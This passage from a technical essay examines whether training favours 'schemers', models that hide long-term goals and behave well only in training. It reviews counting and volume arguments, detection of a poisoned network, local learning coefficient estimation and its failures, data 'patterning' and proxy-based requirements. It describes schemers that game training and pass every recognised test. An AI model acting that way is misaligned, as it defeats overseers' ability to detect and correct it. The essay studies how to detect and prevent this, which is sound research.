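For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares models by how much information it takes to specify them and how much computation they need to choose an action. He assumes that all candidates need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. The intended goal may take a lot of information to specify, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available. Each time it acts, the schemer has to work out what its training rewards, which takes computation but, in Hubinger's view, adds little to the information in its weights.

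A bias towards simplicity would therefore favour schemers, and a bias towards speed would count against them. Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on a speed bias. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss, which suggests that restricting computation too tightly makes models generalise badly. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied network size and didn't measure how much extra computation scheming would take.

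Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning disadvantages it more than needing less information helps it. Every capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values, whatever its goal, so a schemer avoids only the information needed to make one of those concepts its goal. The extra reasoning may also be a greater disadvantage early in training, when a model has less capacity to spare.

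Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs of an opportunity. This counts somewhat against schemers, but many useful abilities also depend on small cues, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

Hubinger measures the disadvantage of the intended solution in bits, where each bit halves its odds. If the disadvantage is 10 bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against the intended solution, and a modest change to training might reverse them. If it is 10,000 bits, developers may have to redesign training. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

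### The odds of guessing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose offer a way to estimate one of the missing quantities, the probability that random starting parameters would land close to a particular trained network in both behaviour and position.

They measure the difference in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs. The usual threshold is 0.01 nats, which for a language model means giving about 1% less probability, on average, to each token that the original would produce. A setting belongs to the neighbourhood only if every point on the straight line between it and the trained network stays below the threshold. The procedure has four steps:

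1. Choose a random direction from the trained network.
2. Search for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the threshold.
3. Calculate how much of the starting distribution's probability lies within that distance in that direction.
4. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

For ordinary volume in n dimensions, the third step would use a number proportional to r^n. Scherlis and Belrose instead weight each point by the starting distribution, because ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, some pixels in their digit images were never used, so changing the network's weights for those pixels by any amount had no effect.

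For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the method gives a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 12 zeros for each parameter. This estimate is far more likely to be too low than too high. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the others. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.2, but in a typical random direction its edge is only 1.4 from the centre. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of radius, so an estimate based on that direction is too low by a factor of about 10^350. Taking more samples hardly helps, because nearly all of the volume lies in directions that random sampling almost never finds.

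To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from the squared gradients that the optimiser Adam records during training. This raised their estimates a lot. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so they can treat a larger estimate as a better one, but they don't know how far even their best estimates fall below the true value.

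They also compared a normally trained image classifier of 3.4 million parameters with a poisoned one. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where both networks performed equally well. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit after about 30,000 steps.

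This is some evidence that volume estimates can distinguish between networks that perform alike in training. Scherlis and Belrose hope, more speculatively, that such estimates could eventually help to detect scheming. But the poisoned network did badly on new images from a familiar source, whereas a schemer would do well on comparable inputs. And if a schemer's goal were simple, the schemer might have a larger volume than the intended solution.

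### Which premises are testable?

The volume estimates are not yet precise enough to decide between schemers and non-schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a difference of about 30 orders of magnitude, but samples from Scherlis and Belrose's method can vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Even a disadvantage of 10,000 bits would be less than 0.001% of the figure for Pythia 31M. Some errors may cancel when researchers compare two similar networks, but nobody has shown that they cancel well enough for this comparison.

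The method also measures only the neighbourhood of one network, while the counting argument concerns all schemers and non-schemers. Reordering the neurons in a single layer of 1,000 gives more than 10^2,567 equivalent networks, most of them far from the original. And the neighbourhood depends on which inputs are used. Scherlis and Belrose used 20 passages of text containing 10,926 tokens for Pythia. Two models that behaved differently only in some rare situation could fall within the same neighbourhood if none of the passages described that situation.

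A more relevant test would compare the volumes of paired models that behave alike on the training data, after researchers have deliberately given one model in each pair a different long-term goal. If the models with the added goal consistently had larger volumes, that would support the counting argument. Researchers would still need to know how often ordinary training reaches each kind of model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would combine both terms of their equation, but they haven't done this.

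Other premises are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model recognises that it is in training and whether it gives up reward during an episode to gain something after it ends. They can also train copies with different random seeds, or split a run partway through, to see how much the training path affects behaviour.

If each run had an independent 25% chance of producing a schemer, the chance of ten runs without one would be about 6%. To use such a result as evidence, researchers would need to be able to recognise a schemer, and good behaviour alone would not show that a model isn't one. The runs would also need to be independent. If path dependence is low, all ten would probably turn out the same way and provide little more evidence than one, so researchers would learn more by varying the training data or the network's design.

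## Can developers measure the landscape and steer training with it?

Good behaviour alone can't show that a model isn't a schemer, so developers would like evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. The local learning coefficient (LLC) might provide some. For realistic networks, researchers have to estimate it by sampling.

### Sampling around a solution

Lau and colleagues proposed the standard estimate. It starts from the trained parameters w*, lets them wander a short distance, and records how much the loss rises on average:

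λ̂ = nβ · [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

Here n is the number of examples and L_n is the average loss on them. The wandering follows stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

w ← w − (ε/2)·[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε.

The gradient term, computed from a small batch of examples, moves the parameters towards lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards w*, so that the samples describe this solution and not a neighbouring one. The number β is an inverse temperature, and a lower β lets the parameters reach higher loss.

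We can see why this recovers the LLC if we ignore the pull. Along a direction with curvature S, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) whatever the value of S, because the parameters spread further where the loss is flatter. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, the correct value for that direction. Directions along which the loss rises as w⁴, or not at all, also give their correct values of ¼ and 0.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from the free-energy formula. At that temperature, n times the average rise in loss is approximately λ·log n, the formula's penalty for complexity. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so multiplying it by an average rise of 0.0014 gives an estimate for λ of about 101.

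Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose true LLCs are known, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, whose true LLCs are unknown, and compared the estimates with one another. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimate and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The estimate can therefore distinguish between networks with the same training loss.

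### Settings that change the answer

The pull towards w* weakens one of the LLC's main advantages. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that in a bowl-shaped loss a direction with curvature S contributes

½ · nβS / (nβS + γ),

which is close to ½ only if nβS is much larger than γ.

In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an LLC of ½, but their sharpnesses are 2 and about 100. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the values *Patterning* uses for a small language model, the estimated LLCs would be roughly 0.08 and 0.45. Rescaling the weights leaves the true LLC unchanged but can change the estimate a lot, so the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness partly applies to LLC estimates too.

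Cullen and colleagues repeatedly measured the same trained network while changing only the sampler's settings. The estimate varied systematically with γ, and they conclude that estimates are comparable only if made with the same settings. They also warn that if the step size is too small, the parameters hardly move and the estimate stays near zero. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ must let the samples cover the whole minimum but exclude nearby minima.

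Researchers retune these settings for each experiment. Step sizes in the five experiments of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003, a factor of 300. Researchers don't always use β = 1/log n either. In one *Patterning* experiment with 200,000 training sequences, that rule would make nβ about 16,400, but the researchers set nβ to 100.

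*From Global to Local* (2025) reports that plain SGLD with bad settings can produce plausible but inaccurate estimates without any obvious warning. A version that adapts the step size to each parameter gave more consistent results, and it failed visibly when the step was too large, by returning invalid numbers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this version for transformers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses it for agents trained by reward.

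### Where the sampler fails

A true LLC is never negative, but estimates sometimes are. This can happen if training stopped before reaching a minimum, because the sampler then finds lower losses nearby. For example, if the loss is ½(w − b)² and training stopped at w = 0, the estimate with nβ = γ = 100 is 0.25 − 37.5b². Stopping 0.1 from the minimum therefore gives −0.125.

In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tried to estimate the LLC for 18 saved versions of small transformers trained on arithmetic. For seven of them, the estimates were negative or failed to converge. In one network, the estimates converged at 117 for the whole model and 147 for one block of a layer. In a bowl-shaped loss with fixed settings, the block's estimate can't be larger than the whole model's, because freezing the other weights can only lower the estimate. The absolute values are therefore not very reliable.

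When Shirodkar restricted the estimate to a single unused neuron, it did not converge under any setting and came out negative. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a harmful change may involve very few directions. A rank-1 adapter, for example, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

Shirodkar proposes a different way to measure a single direction, by moving the parameters a distance t along it and recording how fast the curvature grows. If the curvature grows as t^(2k−2), the loss rises as t^(2k), and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC. For the unused neuron, k was 3, so the contribution was 1/6. The measurement took 18 seconds, while calibrating and running the sampler on the whole network took 453 seconds. But researchers must first find the right direction, and a random one will almost never work.

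The largest models studied with the LLC or closely related methods are a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia language model and a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Estimates at this scale are hard to interpret. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, so the sampled networks made different predictions from the trained model. Pulling the weights back hard enough to prevent this made the estimate depend almost entirely on the pull.

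They instead kept only samples for which the model's predictions barely changed. In that region, the loss was almost exactly an ordinary bowl. At one intermediate temperature, everything beyond curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate, so the difference between w² and w⁴ hardly mattered. The estimate also grew roughly 15-fold as they lowered the temperature 100-fold, with no plateau that they could take as the LLC.

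They also compared the geometry with what the network's components do. By removing and replacing the outputs of individual components, they had identified 26 of the model's 144 as a circuit for completing nested brackets. The ranking of all 144 components by estimated LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

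During training, changes in a component's average curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the component's curvature correlated almost as strongly (0.50) with the importance of a typical component, so most of the match reflected a trend across the whole model.

### Choosing data to favour one solution

*Patterning* proposes choosing training data to make a network more likely to learn a particular solution. Unlike sharpness-aware minimisation, this method does not change the optimiser.

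The method relies on susceptibilities, which describe how much a measured quantity, such as an LLC, would change if the training data contained slightly more of a given example. Researchers estimate them from the same kind of samples as the LLC, by checking how the quantity varies with the loss on that example. They arrange the results in a table χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each example. If dh lists small changes in the examples' weights, the quantities change by

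dμ = χ dh.

To produce a desired change dμ, they solve this equation for the smallest dh that achieves it.

Suppose a wanted rule and an unwanted one both fit three training examples. Giving more weight to the first example raises only the wanted rule's LLC, by 1. Giving more weight to the second raises only the unwanted rule's, also by 1, and the third raises both by 1. The best change reduces the first example's weight, increases the second's by the same amount and leaves the third's alone. This lowers the wanted rule's LLC and raises the unwanted one's. If both rules still fit equally well, Bayesian learning should favour the wanted rule more strongly.

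The researchers first tested the method on a language model with three million parameters. Such models usually develop an "induction circuit", which continues repeated text by copying what followed the same words earlier. The researchers used the susceptibilities to identify tokens associated with this circuit, then retrained models with those tokens given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. With zero weight, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With four times the weight, it formed earlier, and models often had three induction heads (the parts that do the copying) instead of the usual one or two.

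This is a fairly easy test, because anyone who knew what the circuit does might have chosen to remove repeated text. The changes also affected how the model responded to other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words. Measuring susceptibilities for enough tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The researchers expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed for measurement.

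The second experiment is closer to the problem of unintended solutions. Networks had to decide whether sequences of up to 40 parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". A network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences distinguish these two methods, since a network that only compares counts gets all of them wrong.

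The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences, and two kinds stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the counting rule. Both rules reject both kinds, so neither kind is a counterexample to the shortcut. The researchers replaced some of the incorrect training sequences with each kind in turn and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

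| Training data | Change in estimated LLCs | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for the counting rule | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Fell for both rules, but more for the nesting rule | 49.7% |

Both changes shifted the networks in the predicted direction. Steering towards the shortcut worked on all 100 networks, but steering towards the intended rule only partly succeeded. The second change was supposed to work by making the counting rule more complex, but it instead worked by making the nesting rule simpler. The researchers suggest that the theory assumes tiny changes and may not hold for ones this large. The extra sequences may also have affected how quickly networks learned each rule, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of the LLC.

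A developer who knew about the counting shortcut could simply have added sequences like "))((" to the training data. Patterning would be more useful where developers can't produce or label such counterexamples. But to find the right sequences, the researchers needed networks that had learned each rule, and they identified those networks by testing them on the omitted sequences. Like connectivity-based fine-tuning, patterning therefore requires developers to already know something about the shortcut.

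### Many requirements instead of one

Developers could also make the solution set smaller by adding requirements that unintended solutions fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing a single training objective with a large collection of proxies, each with its own loss, data source and maximum acceptable loss. They aim to minimise the probability that the model violates a proxy drawn at random from the whole population of requirements.

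They illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. Suppose hazards make up one moment in 100,000. A model whose loss in hazards is 10 units higher has an average loss only 0.0001 higher, so reducing its loss in routine driving by 0.001 would more than offset the increase. With separate proxies, the model must meet the limit for hazards no matter how well it imitates routine driving.

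Developers can use their framework to test a finished model on requirements it wasn't trained on. Suppose they want to catch models that violate more than 1% of requirements by a margin of over 0.1, where every loss lies between 0 and 1. They draw 600 new requirements, collect 35 new examples for each, and accept the model only if its average loss is within the limit for every requirement. A model that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

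This guarantee holds for any network, however complex, as long as developers stop changing the model before the test and draw the proxies independently. If they use the results to improve the model, they need new proxies to test it again. The test can also miss rare problems. If only one requirement in 10,000 would expose a flaw, 600 random proxies would miss all such requirements about 94% of the time.

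A second result concerns a training algorithm. In each round, it trains a model on a weighted mixture of proxies, then increases the weight of those on which the model did badly. This resembles minimax-regret training. After enough rounds, a system that picks one of the trained models at random each time will, with high probability, satisfy every training proxy on average.

The result assumes that some single model could satisfy almost every requirement with room to spare, and that each round of training comes close to the best possible weighted loss. Applying it can also take a lot of compute. With 1,000 proxies, a remaining margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 31,700 rounds, each of which trains a model. Individual models in the mixture may still violate some requirements.

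The training result covers only the proxies used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies are needed for success to extend to new ones. All their guarantees depend on how well the population of proxies represents what people want. A thousand proxies based on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would not distinguish between "go to the coin" and "move right". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could help write the proxies, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model being trained. A schemer could also pass every proxy it recognised as a test.

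### Do developers need a theory?

These guarantees don't depend on the shape of the landscape, which somewhat supports the view that trial and error is enough. Developers can test models, find failures and add training data that corrects them. This has often worked in small experiments, such as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, without anyone estimating an LLC.

One reply is that trial and error only works if developers notice each error and can recover from it. The engineers in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' steam-engine example could see when a boiler had exploded, but if a model behaves well in every test, developers may not see an error until the model is in use. Repairs can also wear off, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty did with longer training.

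Another objection is that we can't usefully understand a network with billions of parameters, because it may have no simple description. The difficulty of estimating LLCs in Pythia-1B is consistent with this view. However, researchers can make useful predictions from a theory that doesn't explain every parameter, just as engineers use thermodynamics to predict the pressure in a boiler without tracking each molecule. In the parentheses experiment, the researchers predicted which sequences would shift the outcome without working out how the networks implemented either rule.

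The reply is reasonable, but the evidence comes from very small networks, and one of the two predictions was right for the wrong reason. Trial and error has so far worked better on failures that developers can see. The case for a theory rests on failures they can't see, and neither approach has been shown to work on those.

### What would a warning sign have to predict?

A geometric measurement would be useful as a warning only if it detected that a network was learning an unintended solution before a behavioural test did. Developers would need to fix the sampler's settings and the threshold for concern in advance, since changing them can change the result. The measurement would also have to predict unintended solutions better than measurements that need less compute, such as training loss or ordinary curvature.

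Developers cannot steer training by changes in the LLC alone, because it measures only complexity. They would also need to know what each value means for the rule the network follows. In the cheese maze, the LLC rose when agents learned the intended goal, and it would have stayed steady in an agent that kept heading for the corner.

False alarms would matter too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training runs produce a model with an unintended goal, and a warning sign flags nine of those models along with 5% of the other 990. Developers would then have about 59 flagged models and would still need a way to identify the nine with an unintended goal.

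The experiments described so far haven't passed such a test. In the parentheses task, the researchers used the networks' behaviour to identify which rule each one followed before looking for sequences to add. In the cheese maze, the researchers had designed the task so that going to the corner would be an easy mistake. Juneja and colleagues came closer, because they grouped their language models using only the loss on ordinary examples, but they still needed a challenge set to interpret the groups.
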